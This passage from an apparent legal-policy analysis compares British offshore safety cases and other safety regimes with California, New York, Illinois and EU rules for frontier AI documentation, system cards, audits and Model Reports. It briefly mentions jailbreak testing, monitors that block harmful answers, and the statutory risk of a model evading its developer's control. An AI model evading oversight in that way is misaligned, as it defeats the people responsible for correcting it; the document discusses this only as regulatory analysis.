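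The preferred precaution is to remove a hazard by design, followed by preventing accidents, detecting them, controlling them and limiting their effects, in that order. HSE considers physical design more dependable than working procedures, so it would likely question a safety case that relied mainly on telling workers to be careful, even if the case described those instructions accurately.

HSE also expects the safety case to be self-contained. The safety case may cite supporting material, but it must itself include every integral part of the argument. This is stricter than the general definition of a safety case. An AI company that had spread its argument over several documents would have to bring the essential parts together in one document before an offshore assessor would accept it.

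### "As low as reasonably practicable"

The last ground for finding a demonstration deficient is that the operator could reasonably do more. It comes from the "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP) test, which is used throughout British safety law and lets a company leave out a precaution only if its cost would be grossly disproportionate to its benefit.

HSE divides risk into three regions. Risks in the highest region are unacceptable, and reducing them may be so beneficial that cost is irrelevant. Risks in the middle region are acceptable only if they are ALARP, and the operator must justify them more rigorously as they approach the upper limit. Risks in the lowest region are broadly acceptable, but the operator should still look for reasonable improvements. The offshore industry has typically set the upper limit at a 1 in 1,000 chance of death per year for an individual worker.

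An operator can often settle the question by following established good practice, meaning standards that HSE recognises as satisfying the law when properly applied. Where good practice is unclear or may not be enough, the operator has to assess the risks systematically. Frontier AI developers would presumably have to do this for now, because they and regulators have had little time to agree on good practice.

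Sometimes the operator can compare costs and benefits numerically. Let C be the cost of a precaution, Δp the reduction in the yearly probability of an accident, N the number of deaths in that accident, and T the remaining life of the platform in years. Then

cost per death averted = C / (Δp × N × T)

For example, a £1 million fire wall might cut the annual chance of a fire that kills 20 people from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000, on a platform with 25 years left. It would avert an expected 0.0005 × 20 × 25 = 0.25 deaths, at a cost of £4 million per death averted.

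In 2006 HSE put the value of preventing a death at £1 million. The wall costs £4 million per death averted, so it would fail an ordinary cost-benefit analysis, but the law requires a safety measure unless its cost is *grossly* disproportionate to the benefit. Offshore companies typically set that limit by multiplying HSE's figure by six, which HSE regarded as the minimum for the industry. The limit here is therefore £6 million, and the company has to build the wall.

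If the wall cost £2 million, the cost per death averted would be £8 million, and the company could argue that the wall was too expensive. But that argument would depend heavily on the estimate of risk. If the wall reduced the probability by twice as much as estimated, the cost per death averted would fall back to £4 million. HSE therefore advises caution with these calculations and leaves operators to apply a higher multiplier where appropriate, for example to very novel designs.

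HSE puts the burden of justification on the operator. The operator should take any practicable precaution unless it can show that the cost is grossly disproportionate. The burden is heavier in a criminal trial, where section 40 of the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 requires the accused to *prove* that it was not reasonably practicable to do more. The 2015 Regulations apply that section to offshore cases.

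Since 2005 the regulations have required operators to demonstrate compliance with safety law, which includes the ALARP duty, rather than expressly demonstrate that major accident risks are ALARP. HSE explained at the time that the change did not lower the standard. A lawyer who read only the list of required demonstrations could miss the ALARP duty, so a reader may have to follow the regulations' references to other statutes to know what a safety case must show.

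### After acceptance

Once the regulator has accepted a safety case, the 2015 Regulations require the operator to follow the procedures and arrangements it describes that may affect people's safety or the environment. An operator that departs from the case has a defence if it did so because following the case would have been against the interests of safety and there was no time to revise it. HSE tells inspectors to enforce this duty for significant matters, not small oversights.

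This duty gives operators a reason to write carefully, because a company that promises monthly inspections may later have to explain why it inspected only every quarter. A model card normally carries no equivalent duty. If a developer writes in one that staff review flagged conversations, it is describing its current practice, which it may be free to change unless another law or a contract prevents it.

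Operators must thoroughly review the case within five years of its first acceptance and at least every five years after that, and send the regulator a summary of the results. The regulator can order an earlier review. Operators must also revise the case for a material change to the installation, normally submitting the revision three months ahead. The revision has no effect until the regulator accepts it.

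A rule like that would be awkward for a developer that updates its model every few weeks. Offshore operators can reduce this problem by including expected changes in the safety case, and HSE does not limit how many a case can cover. An AI developer could similarly define a range of permitted updates in advance, if it could show that its safety argument held for the whole range.

The regulator may direct an operator to revise its safety case, giving reasons and at least 28 days to do it. If the regulator doesn't accept the revision, it can suspend the safety case, and the installation must then stop operating. It can also prohibit operation when it believes the proposed precautions against a major accident are insufficient. The operator may appeal to the Secretary of State, but the decision stays in force in the meantime.

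Breaking the 2015 Regulations is a crime punishable by up to two years in prison, a fine, or both. If an installation has no accepted safety case, HSE usually starts with an improvement notice, although inspectors should also consider prosecution.

### Nuclear sites, automated vehicles and high-rise buildings

Other regimes also require companies to argue for safety, but they differ in what a company must show and when a regulator decides. The table omits health software, for which England's National Health Service requires clinical safety cases.

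| Regime | Main document | What it must show | Regulator's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offshore installations, UK | Safety case for the installation | The operator has identified major hazards and controls the risks as safety law requires | Acceptance before operation |
| Nuclear sites, UK | Safety cases from design to decommissioning | Operations are safe within stated conditions and limits | Site licence, then permission for steps the regulator selects |
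| Fully automated vehicles, EU | Documentation of the driving system and the maker's safety management | The system poses no unreasonable risk to occupants or other road users | Type approval before sale |
| Automated vehicles, UN rules | Safety case for the driving system | The system is free of unreasonable risk | Depends on the approval system of each country that applies the rules |
| High-rise residential buildings, England | Safety case report | Those responsible have assessed the risks of fire spread and structural failure and taken reasonable steps against them | Certificate, usually after people have moved in |

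A British nuclear operator needs a site licence, whose conditions require it to make adequate arrangements for producing and assessing safety cases, and to identify the limits within which it can operate safely. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) decides which steps need its permission, and the operator's own organisation must examine the rest, so ONR does not formally approve every case. In its published principles, ONR also expects a safety case to identify areas of optimism and uncertainty as well as strengths, and a developer that reported only its best test results would fall well short of that.

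EU Regulation 2022/1426 requires a manufacturer seeking approval for a fully automated vehicle to describe the driving system and the conditions in which it can operate, and to show that the system poses no unreasonable risk. The approval authority audits the documentation and the company's safety management, and has the vehicle tested. The tests provide an independent check of the manufacturer's argument against the vehicle's behaviour, which the offshore paperwork review does not provide by itself.

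The United Nations forum that harmonises vehicle rules has drawn up requirements for automated driving systems that explicitly include a safety case. They also include physical tests, monitoring of vehicles on the road and an audit of the manufacturer's safety management. They have legal effect only in countries that apply them, so a manufacturer still has to check the law in each market.

Automated driving is the closest of these regimes to frontier AI because it also covers software that learned some of its behaviour from data. But a car's maker can restrict it to certain roads, speeds and weather, and regulators can compare it with a human driver. Both the setting and the standard of comparison are harder to specify for a general-purpose model.

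England's Building Safety Act 2022 followed the fire at Grenfell Tower in London, which killed 72 people. Its rules for occupied buildings apply to those at least 18 metres or seven storeys high with at least two homes, as Thomson Snell & Passmore's *Building Safety Act 2022* (2026) explains. The person or company with the main legal responsibility for the building must write a safety case report. They must also apply for a building assessment certificate when the Building Safety Regulator tells them to, and include the report in the application.

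Inside Housing's *BSR changing approach to building assessment certificates after two-thirds refused* quotes the regulator's own figure that it had refused 66% of these applications in the year to that point. This is not a refusal rate for safety case reports alone, because applications include other material, such as evidence of how residents can take part in safety decisions. But the regulator said that refusals often occurred because applicants concentrated on "process compliance rather than effective management of safety", which is very close to the distinction between describing a process and demonstrating an outcome. Many applications from volunteer-run companies had failed to show adequate arrangements against structural failure and the spread of fire.

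The regulator was partly at fault. It acknowledged that volunteer-run companies had struggled with the requirements and that these difficulties had added to residents' costs. Assessments were taking twice as long as it had expected. It promised simpler criteria and clearer guidance on what makes a risk assessment suitable, which suggests that some applicants had not known what was required. A legislature that demanded safety cases from AI developers before there was agreement on how to assess them could expect similar problems.

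The regulator gave more specific reasons on 30 October 2025, when it refused a proposal to repair a nine-storey block of student housing in Islington, London. The application was for building work, so it did not involve a safety case report. Mondaq's *When The Regulator Says No* reports that the regulator was concerned about a lack of compartmentation (barriers that stop a fire from spreading through a building), combustible materials in the external walls, and long escape routes along unventilated corridors. It also objected to using a water mist system instead of sprinklers. The applicant had to persuade the regulator that the mist system was an adequate substitute, and an exact description of the system would not have done that.

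The owner was already suing several of the companies involved in the construction, and £19.7 million of its roughly £35 million claim was for the proposed repairs. After the refusal, the court kept the June 2026 trial on liability but postponed the question of how much money was due. The owner could not legally begin the repairs.

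## When does a system card satisfy American frontier AI law?

California, New York and Illinois require developers of frontier models to publish a transparency report with each new release. All three let a developer use a system card as the report, provided the card contains the information the law lists. No regulator has to approve the card, and the card does not have to argue that the model is safe. The largest developers have further duties that publishing a card does not fulfill.

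### California's transparency report

SB 53 covers general-purpose models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train, including any later fine-tuning. A company that trains one is a "frontier developer". It is a "large frontier developer" if the company and its affiliates also had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. The heavier duties apply only to large frontier developers.

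The most important provision here is section 22757.12(c), in the text reproduced by AGORA. Its first paragraph lists the basic facts described earlier, which every frontier developer must publish. The second lists the risk summaries that a large developer must add, along with a summary of the other steps it took to follow its frontier AI framework. The developer may publish all of this at release, whereas the operator of a North Sea production platform must submit its safety case six months ahead.

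Under the third paragraph, a developer that publishes the required information inside a larger document, such as a system card, "shall be deemed in compliance with the applicable paragraph". "Deemed" here means that the law treats the duty as met once the developer has published the information, whatever kind of document it appears in.

The words "applicable paragraph" limit the clause's effect. A large developer whose card gave the basic facts but left out the risk assessments would satisfy the first paragraph but violate the second. The clause also does not affect the rest of SB 53, including the duty to follow a framework and the ban on materially false statements about catastrophic risk.

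In the earlier example, a chatbot gave no harmful answers in 1,000 attempts to get instructions for a chemical weapon. If a large developer's system card reported this test, said that the result is compatible with 30 successful attacks a month before monitoring, and disclosed that no outside evaluator took part, it would satisfy section 22757.12(c) as long as it also contained the other listed items. The developer has to disclose the extent of outside evaluation, but it may report that there was none. A developer that published a thorough safety case but did not list the supported languages would not satisfy the section.

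SB 53 does specify the kind of harm that developers must assess. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve the model doing one of the following:

- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
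- carrying out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

This is a rough counterpart to the offshore definition of a major accident. It defines which outcomes a developer should assess, but not how unlikely they must be before the developer can release the model. It also leaves out much of what system cards usually cover. For example, a chapter on biased answers may be useful to readers, but SB 53 does not require it.

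The legislature left the quality of the report largely to the developer. According to *SB 53* (2025), an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection written shortly before the bill passed, the bill sets no particular standards for the disclosures and only requires developers to explain "whether and how" they assess and manage catastrophic risks. The statute encourages developers to match industry best practice in their reports but expressly does not require it. The Office of Emergency Services must review the safety incident reports that developers send it, but no agency has a similar duty to review transparency reports.

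### The duty to follow a framework

A large frontier developer must also "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a frontier AI framework. This duty is stronger than the duty to publish a report because the developer must follow the framework.

The framework must describe the developer's approach to ten matters, including the thresholds at which a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, the safeguards that follow, the use of outside assessors, the protection of model weights (the model's learned numbers) from theft, and the risks from the company's internal use of its models. The developer must also describe how it reviews its risk assessments and the adequacy of its safeguards when deciding whether to deploy a model. This is close to the question addressed in a safety case, but the law requires the company only to describe how it will approach that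 question.

*Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for laboratory staff from the evaluation organisation METR, points out that the commitments a developer makes in its framework are legally binding. If the developer breaks them, California's Attorney General can sue for a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. What the developer must do therefore depends on what it chose to promise.

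Whether releasing the chatbot breaks the law depends on what the developer's framework promises, even if the model, the test and the system card stay the same. If the framework promises at least 1,000 attack attempts before each release, the developer has kept its promise. If it instead promises not to release a model unless the plausible upper limit, after monitoring, is no more than one usable answer a month, releasing the chatbot would break the law, because the limit in the example was three.

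A developer could make a safety case a legal requirement for itself. If it promised in its framework to write an argument before every release that the remaining risk was acceptable, a system card containing only test results would not be enough. Feakins and colleagues noted that some developers have added safety cases to their safety policies. Whether California could enforce such a policy would depend on the policy's wording and on whether it was part of the developer's published framework.

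The developer can also change the promises in its framework. It must review the framework at least once a year and, after a material change, publish the new version with a justification within 30 days. The statute does not require the new version to be as strict as the old one, so a developer that expected to miss its own limit could raise the limit first and explain why. But the change would be public, and critics could ask why it came just before a release.

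A large developer must also publish a new transparency report for a "substantially modified" model, and its framework must explain how it decides whether a modification is substantial. This gives the developer some room for judgement about which updates require a new report, which matters because developers can change a model many times after its first release.

Enforcement has two gaps. The penalty provision covers only large frontier developers, so a smaller developer must publish the basic facts but faces no penalty under that provision if it doesn't. For large developers, the maximum penalty is small compared with their revenue. A company just above the $500 million revenue threshold would pay at most 0.2% of a year's revenue for one violation, and a bigger company would pay a smaller share.

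### Redactions

A developer may remove text from its published documents when necessary to protect trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe the kind of material it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and it must keep the unredacted information for five years.

Such a rule is reasonable, because a detailed account of an attack that got past a chatbot's safeguards could help someone repeat it. But the details that make a safety argument convincing are often the sensitive ones. A reader might learn that a monitor blocked most attacks but not which ones it missed, and so could not judge whether the monitor was good enough.

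Under British offshore law, the regulator can demand more information and withhold acceptance until it arrives. SB 53 requires a developer to keep the unredacted information for five years but not to send it to anyone routinely. This preserves evidence for a later investigation or lawsuit but gives the public no additional information at the time of release.

Some risk assessments never become public. Large developers send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months, and these summaries are exempt from California's public records law. An earlier version of the bill would have made the assessments public. The Assembly committee's analysis lists the change among those made to meet opponents' concerns.

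### New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) repealed the version the legislature passed in 2025 and replaced it with one that closely follows California's law. The new version has the same definition of catastrophic risk, the same required contents for the transparency report and the same clause on system cards. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* notes that the amendment also cut the maximum penalties to a tenth of what they were. The maximum is now $1 million for a developer's first violation and $3 million for each later one.

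A small difference in wording between the two laws could matter. A California framework "describes how" the developer "approaches" the ten matters, while a New York framework must describe "in detail" how it "handles" them. Kodama and Chen read this as requiring a more detailed document in New York. A company that wrote only that it "considers expert input" on risk thresholds would face more legal risk there. But "in detail" applies to the framework, and New York still requires only summaries in the transparency report.

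New York also forbids a large developer to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. The statement must give the company's names, addresses, major owners and contacts. This requirement resembles the offshore rule against operating without an accepted safety case, but the disclosure statement contains no information about the model's dangers. State officials can use it only to find out whom to contact about a dangerous model. The penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day.

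The most important difference may be that a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services will administer the law and can make rules to implement it. The office may consider requiring further reports or publications, including having developers send it their frameworks. It could therefore ask for better evidence without a new statute. The bill does not expressly give the office power to approve models before release, and it does not require an independent audit.

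### Illinois and the annual audit

In July 2026, Illinois went further with SB 315, which repeats most of California's text but also requires large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* calls SB 315 the first American law to require annual third-party compliance audits of these companies. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) contrasts it with earlier laws that relied on developers' own documents and compliance reports.

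The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) imposes duties to have a framework and to commission audits, both starting on 1 January 2028. A company that becomes a large frontier developer after that date has 90 days before the audit requirement applies.

Illinois has the same clause on system cards, but a separate paragraph requires large developers to provide their summaries of risk assessments in a machine-readable format, so that others can check claims about the model more easily. The clause on system cards does not cover this requirement. A card could therefore contain all the right information and still leave the developer in breach because of its file format. The act does not define "machine-readable", so it is unclear whether an ordinary PDF would qualify.

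The auditor must be competent, which includes having worked with people with technical expertise in frontier model safety. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other. The developer may pay for the work, but the payment cannot depend on the result. The developer must give the auditor access to everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of the published documents. It can require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises and take no copies.

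The audit covers compliance with section 10 of the act, which contains the duties on frameworks, transparency reports, internal risk summaries, redactions and false statements. The auditor's report must describe whether the developer has "substantially complied", explain any material deviations, and assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including whether it has put senior people in charge and given them enough authority. The required contents do not include a conclusion that a model is safe.

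The same duty could still produce a demanding audit at one company and a shallow one at another, because an auditor checking whether a developer followed its framework has to examine whatever the developer promised in it. If the developer promised 1,000 attack attempts, the auditor can count them in the test logs. If it promised that the remaining risk would be below a stated limit, the auditor has to assess whether the tests support that conclusion, which raises the questions about representative attacks and independent trials discussed earlier.

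Other parts of the act support a demanding reading. An auditor would hardly need technical knowledge of frontier models just to confirm that a document was on a website. Section 10 also prohibits materially false statements about catastrophic risk, and such statements are hard to check without looking at the evidence for them. When the act describes what would count as equivalent to its own requirements, it refers to federal audits of a developer's "assessment of catastrophic risks." A developer could reply that the legislature wrote "compliance" when it could have written "safety." The narrower reading fits the words better, but the act leaves auditors considerable room to examine substance.

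The audit is also annual, while developers may release several models in a year, so an auditor could discover months after a release that the developer had skipped a promised test. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the Attorney General. If a developer has not followed its framework, for instance, the Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. But a bad audit does not automatically suspend the model, whereas an oil platform's operations can be suspended if its revised safety case is rejected.

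### Outside verification in California

California's SB 53 does not require audits. According to the Assembly committee's analysis, an earlier version would have required independent audits from 2030, but this was among the requirements dropped. The state took up audits again a year later in two laws, which the governor approved on 9 September 2026.

SB 813 creates a category of "independent verification organizations", auditors that the state's Government Operations Agency has recognised as expert in assessing the risks of AI systems and choosing suitable tests. By 1 January 2028 the agency must write the application requirements, the criteria for recognition, and procedures for suspending or removing an organisation. *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from the office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, describes the law as the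 first such framework in the country.

In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, the fact that an audit took place under a standard identified through SB 813 is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action", according to the law's final text, which GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces. Verification by one of these organisations does not give a company a complete defence, and it does not create a presumption that the company acted properly, which the other side would then have to rebut.

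A court may consider a developer's audit, but the developer can still lose. Suppose a chatbot's developer commissioned an audit and a user later obtained usable weapon instructions from the chatbot. The developer could offer the audit as evidence that it had been careful. The injured party could answer that the auditor had looked only at English-language tests. The law does not specify how much weight a court should give either argument. It mentions only that an audit was performed, although a court would presumably want to know what the auditor found.

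SB 813 also does not require any developer to hire a verifier or have an audit before releasing a model. A company is not liable merely because it fails to meet a standard under the law, and the state does not endorse any system. An analysis by the California Assembly, apparently of an earlier version, describes an "advanced safety standard" for systems that substantially exceeded the minimum requirements and achieved "demonstrable outcomes". The final law has no such standard, which would have been closer to a judgement on safety itself.

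AB 1405 regulates AI auditors. According to the official digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the agency must set up a public register by 1 January 2029, and from that date only registered auditors may sell or conduct covered AI audits. SB 813 defines a covered audit as one that examines the internal controls, processes or systems a company needs in order to comply with state law. Registered auditors must follow independence rules, and each audit report must include a signed statement that the auditor followed the law's requirements. The agency can investigate misconduct and remove an auditor from the register. The digest mentions no defence or presumption for a company that passes an audit.

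These laws make outside verification more credible but don't require it. They may still make it easier to require later. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a policy organisation, described them to MLex (2026) as a first step towards the infrastructure for mandatory audits. If a legislature required audits before there were enough competent auditors, the audits could be poor, or there could be a backlog like the one at England's Building Safety Regulator.

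The table sets out the position under each law.

| Law | When it applies | Can a system card serve as the transparency report? | Must an outsider check? | Must the developer prove safety before release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Already in force | Yes, if it contains the listed information | No | No |
| New York RAISE Act | From 1 January 2027 | Yes, on the same terms | No | No |
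| Illinois SB 315 | Framework and audits from 1 January 2028 | Yes, but the risk summaries must also be machine-readable | Yes, every year, for compliance | No |
| California SB 813 | Agency's criteria due by 1 January 2028 | Not covered | No; audits are voluntary | No |
| California AB 1405 | Registration from 1 January 2029 | Not covered | No; it regulates those who audit | No |

### How federal law could change the state duties

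Congress could override any of these laws, and SB 53 expressly does not apply where federal law pre-empts it. The states have also planned for a federal law that applies alongside their own, and Illinois has the most demanding requirements for that case.

In California and New York, officials can designate a federal law or guidance document whose rules on reporting safety incidents are at least substantially equivalent to the state's. A developer that follows the federal rules then counts as complying with the state's incident-reporting rules, but it still has to publish its framework and transparency reports.

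In Illinois, a developer can satisfy the whole act by following a designated federal law, but only if that law requires independent audits at least substantially equivalent to the state's. A federal law requiring only disclosure would not qualify, so developers would still need their Illinois audits unless Congress also overrode state law.

Whether a system card would satisfy a federal bill would depend on what the bill required developers to do. If they must "publish" their test results, an accurate card could be enough. If they must "retain" an auditor, a card would be part of what the auditor examines. If they must "demonstrate" before release that the risk is below some limit, they would need the kind of argument found in a safety case, even if the bill never used that term.

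### The case for starting with disclosure

The best argument for these laws is that people don't yet agree on what a frontier developer should have to prove. An offshore inspector can compare a fire pump with established good practice and decades of accident records. An inspector assessing a chatbot would have much less to compare it with, and might approve a weak argument because it was long or reject a good one because it was unfamiliar. When many developers publish their methods and results, researchers can compare them, and a legislature can later base its standards on that experience. New York's legislature lists building a "transparent evidence environment" among its reasons for the law.

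Disclosure is also less burdensome than licensing and can start sooner. The major developers already had frameworks before SB 53, but the California legislature found that not all of them reported consistently enough to protect the public. Requiring everyone to publish the same basic information was achievable. The governor had vetoed SB 1047, California's previous and more ambitious frontier AI bill. SB 53 is much narrower, and it still drew opposition from business groups even though the developer Anthropic supported it. A stricter bill might not have become law.

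The objection to relying on disclosure is that it leaves the developer to decide which thresholds to use, whether the evidence is good enough and whether to release the model. The public can usually read about the decision only at about the time it takes effect. Customers of most products can respond to bad disclosures by buying elsewhere, but this offers little protection against catastrophic misuse of a model, because the victims may not be customers.

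Binding frameworks could also encourage weak promises. A promise to keep a risk below a specific number is much easier for the Attorney General to enforce, and for an auditor in Illinois to check, than a promise to "take appropriate measures." A careful lawyer might therefore advise a developer to remove the commitments that would make its framework useful. Public criticism and New York's requirement for detail create some pressure to keep them.

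Disclosure is much easier to defend as a first stage than as a permanent substitute for demonstrating safety. The lack of agreed standards is a reason not to make a regulator approve every model yet, but it is a poor reason to let developers omit the level of risk they will tolerate or the reasoning that connects their tests to it, since they need both to make their own decisions. A legislature could require developers to state both in the transparency report without giving any official the power to approve the report. New York's new office may be able to ask for something similar through its power to consider further reporting requirements.

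## What must a developer show the EU's AI Office?

In the EU, a frontier developer can sign a code of practice that commits it to writing a report on each of its most advanced models, explaining why the model's risk is acceptable. It sends the report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI. This report is much closer to a safety case than an American transparency report is. But signing the code is voluntary, and a developer that has sent its report can release the model without waiting for anyone to accept the report.

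### The layers of documentation

The EU's AI Act requires documentation from every provider of a general-purpose model, meaning the company that places the model on the EU market. According to the European Commission's *Article 53* page, the provider must write technical documentation that covers the model's training, testing and evaluation results and the items listed in Annex XI. The AI Office and national authorities receive this documentation only if they request it. The provider must also give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its capabilities and limitations, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of free and open-source models don't have to write the technical documentation or inform companies that build on the model, unless the model poses a systemic risk.

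Article 53 mostly requires providers to disclose information, though in confidence. Article 55 adds duties for models with systemic risk. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 55* page defines a systemic risk as one specific to highly capable general-purpose models that could cause widespread harm, for instance to public health or security. Providers must test these models adversarially, "assess and mitigate" the systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft and intrusion. A provider can't meet the duty to mitigate a risk just by describing it, but Article 55 sets no limit on how much risk may remain.

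The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. In a statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, the experts who drafted the code's rules for these models said they had assumed the rules would cover about 5 to 15 companies. They warned that the threshold could soon cover hundreds of models.

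The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, offers one way to meet these duties. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models, Transparency Chapter* (Oliver and Bommasani, 2025) includes a Model Documentation Form that collects the information for Article 53 in one place. The form resembles a model card, with entries for intended uses, architecture, training data and energy use. The recommended length is about 20 words for the architecture and 400 for the training process.

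Unlike a model card, the form is mostly for selected readers. For example, the AI Office can learn the exact number of parameters (the model's learned numbers), while companies building on the model get only a range. The AI Office must give a legal basis and a purpose when it requests an item, and may request only what it strictly needs. The Code encourages developers to consider publishing the form but does not require them to.

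*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models, Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) adds two documents for models with systemic risk. The Safety and Security Framework explains how the developer will assess and reduce risk across its models, much like a frontier AI framework in California. The Safety and Security Model Report (Model Report) applies that method to a particular model.

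| Document | Source of the duty | Who receives it | Must it justify the model's risk? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation | Article 53 and Annex XI | AI Office and national authorities, on request | No |
| Model Documentation Form | Code, Transparency chapter | Companies building on the model receive some items; authorities can request others | No |
| Safety and Security Framework | Code, Safety and Security chapter | AI Office; the public may get a summary | It must justify the criteria for acceptable risk |
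| Model Report | Code, Safety and Security chapter | AI Office; the public may get a summary | Yes |

### What goes into a Model Report

The Code divides the commitment to write a Model Report into seven measures. Measure 7.1 requires much of the same information as a system card, including the model's architecture, capabilities, expected uses and versions. The developer must also describe how it intends the model to behave, including the topics on which the model should refuse instructions. It must also provide the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before a user's message.

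Measure 7.2, "Reasons for proceeding", requires the developer to provide "a detailed justification for why the systemic risks stemming from the model are acceptable" and to list the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. The developer must also describe how it decided to go ahead and whether outside evaluators influenced the decision. The American laws have no counterpart to this measure.

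The justification must use criteria from the developer's Framework. For each systemic risk, the developer normally defines measurable tiers of capability, including at least one that the model has not reached. It must justify how using these tiers keeps the risk acceptable. Samwald and colleagues also require a safety margin in case the model becomes more capable after the assessment, the tests underestimated its capabilities, or people get around the safeguards.

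A signatory may proceed only if it has determined that the risk is acceptable. Otherwise it must take measures such as withholding the model, restricting access or adding safeguards, and then repeat the assessment.

The chatbot in the earlier example passed 1,000 test attacks, but the results were compatible with up to three usable answers a month after monitoring. If the developer had set a limit of one a month, the Code would not let the developer release the chatbot. If the developer also added a safety margin by assuming that the monitor blocks only seven in ten harmful answers instead of nine, the upper figure would rise from three a month to nine.

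But the Code doesn't require a limit in that form. The developer could instead use a capability tier and argue that the model isn't capable enough to help a novice build a weapon. The number of successful jailbreaks would then matter less. The Code also allows qualitative estimates of risk, such as "moderate" or "critical". Two developers could therefore follow the same measure and produce arguments that are hard to compare.

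Measure 7.3 requires the developer to describe how it looked for risks, what it assumed about the model's use, and how it conducted and scored its tests. The developer must also include all evaluation results relevant to understanding the systemic risks, compare the risk with and without safeguards, and state the safeguards' limitations.

The developer must also provide at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and the AI Office can ask for more. Random selection stops the developer from choosing only flattering examples, but five samples can miss a whole category of inputs. If a fifth of the chatbot's test attacks were in languages other than English, five random samples would include none of them about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33).

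Measure 7.4 requires any available reports from independent evaluators and security reviewers. If no outsider tested the model, the developer must explain why it met the conditions for skipping outside testing. California does not require this explanation. Kodama and Chen note that one exemption covers a new model that counts as "similarly safe or safer" than an existing one.

Under Measure 7.5, the developer would report developments with consequences beyond the model itself, such as a training technique that makes powerful models much cheaper to build, or a change that makes a model's written reasoning harder for people to follow.

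Under Measure 7.6, the developer must update the report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined the report's justification. These grounds include a serious incident, a near miss or better ways of testing. If the developer causes the problem by deliberately changing the model, it must finish a new assessment before releasing the change. It must also update the reports on its most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions.

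Finally, Measure 7.7 requires the developer to give the AI Office the report by the time it places the model on the market, with only the redactions that national security law requires. If the AI Office believes the developer is acting in good faith, the developer can send the full report, with the evidence, up to 15 business days late. It must still immediately send an interim report with the material from Measures 7.2 and 7.5, which includes the justification.

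### How close is a Model Report to a safety case?

A good Model Report would be a safety case for the model's systemic risks. Its top claim would be that those risks are acceptable. It would also set out the developer's criteria, assumptions, reasoning and evidence, and the conditions under which the argument would no longer be valid. The chatbot's system card lacked most of these.

The Code requires the developer to provide all relevant test results and the known limitations of its safeguards, but it does not expressly require the developer to answer the best evidence against its own conclusion. A developer might disclose a jailbreak and declare the risk acceptable without explaining why the jailbreak does not change that conclusion. The AI Office could reasonably say that such a justification was not detailed enough.

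The commitments are also narrower in scope. They apply to models, although developers must take into account the systems in which people will foreseeably use them. A Model Report need only address systemic harms, so it would not establish that a chatbot was safe enough for a particular hospital or school.

The largest difference is who approves the document. Under the Code, a Framework or Model Report is "confirmed" when the developer has obtained the approvals required by its own governance procedures. An offshore operator must wait for the regulator to accept its safety case, whereas a developer may send its Model Report to the AI Office on the day it releases the model.

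The AI Office sees the developer's method earlier. A developer must confirm its Framework at least two weeks before placing the model on the market, and give it to the Office within five business days of confirming it. That could leave the Office about a week to read the Framework's criteria before release, and no time to check whether the model meets them.

Officials can still act after a model's release, which may be adequate for a chatbot on the developer's servers, since the developer can switch it off or limit access. Acting after release is much less useful for a model people can download, because the developer can't retrieve their copies.

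### How OpenAI maps its documents to the rules

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is intended to meet several laws at once. It is both OpenAI's frontier AI framework under California's SB 53 and the public summary of the company's Safety and Security Framework under the EU Code. OpenAI's older Preparedness Framework remains the company's own policy for severe risks and may go beyond the legal minimum.

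OpenAI uses "Model Report" for the document that records its assessment of a model, and equates it with California's transparency report. It also publishes details in system cards. The same material can serve both California's and the EU's legal purposes, but California requires publication and allows redactions for trade secrets, while the AI Office must receive an unredacted version. OpenAI would presumably need at least two versions whenever the report contains sensitive details.

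In wording close to the Code's, OpenAI commits to documenting why a model's systemic risks are acceptable and when that justification may no longer hold. The document containing this commitment is also OpenAI's framework in California, so the state's Attorney General could arguably enforce the commitment too. OpenAI might answer that the passage only describes what it does for the EU, although the text does not limit it that way.

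OpenAI has also applied a safety margin by treating models as having crossed a capability threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence that they had. It regards the abilities it draws out in one round of testing as a lower bound on what people may later get from the model.

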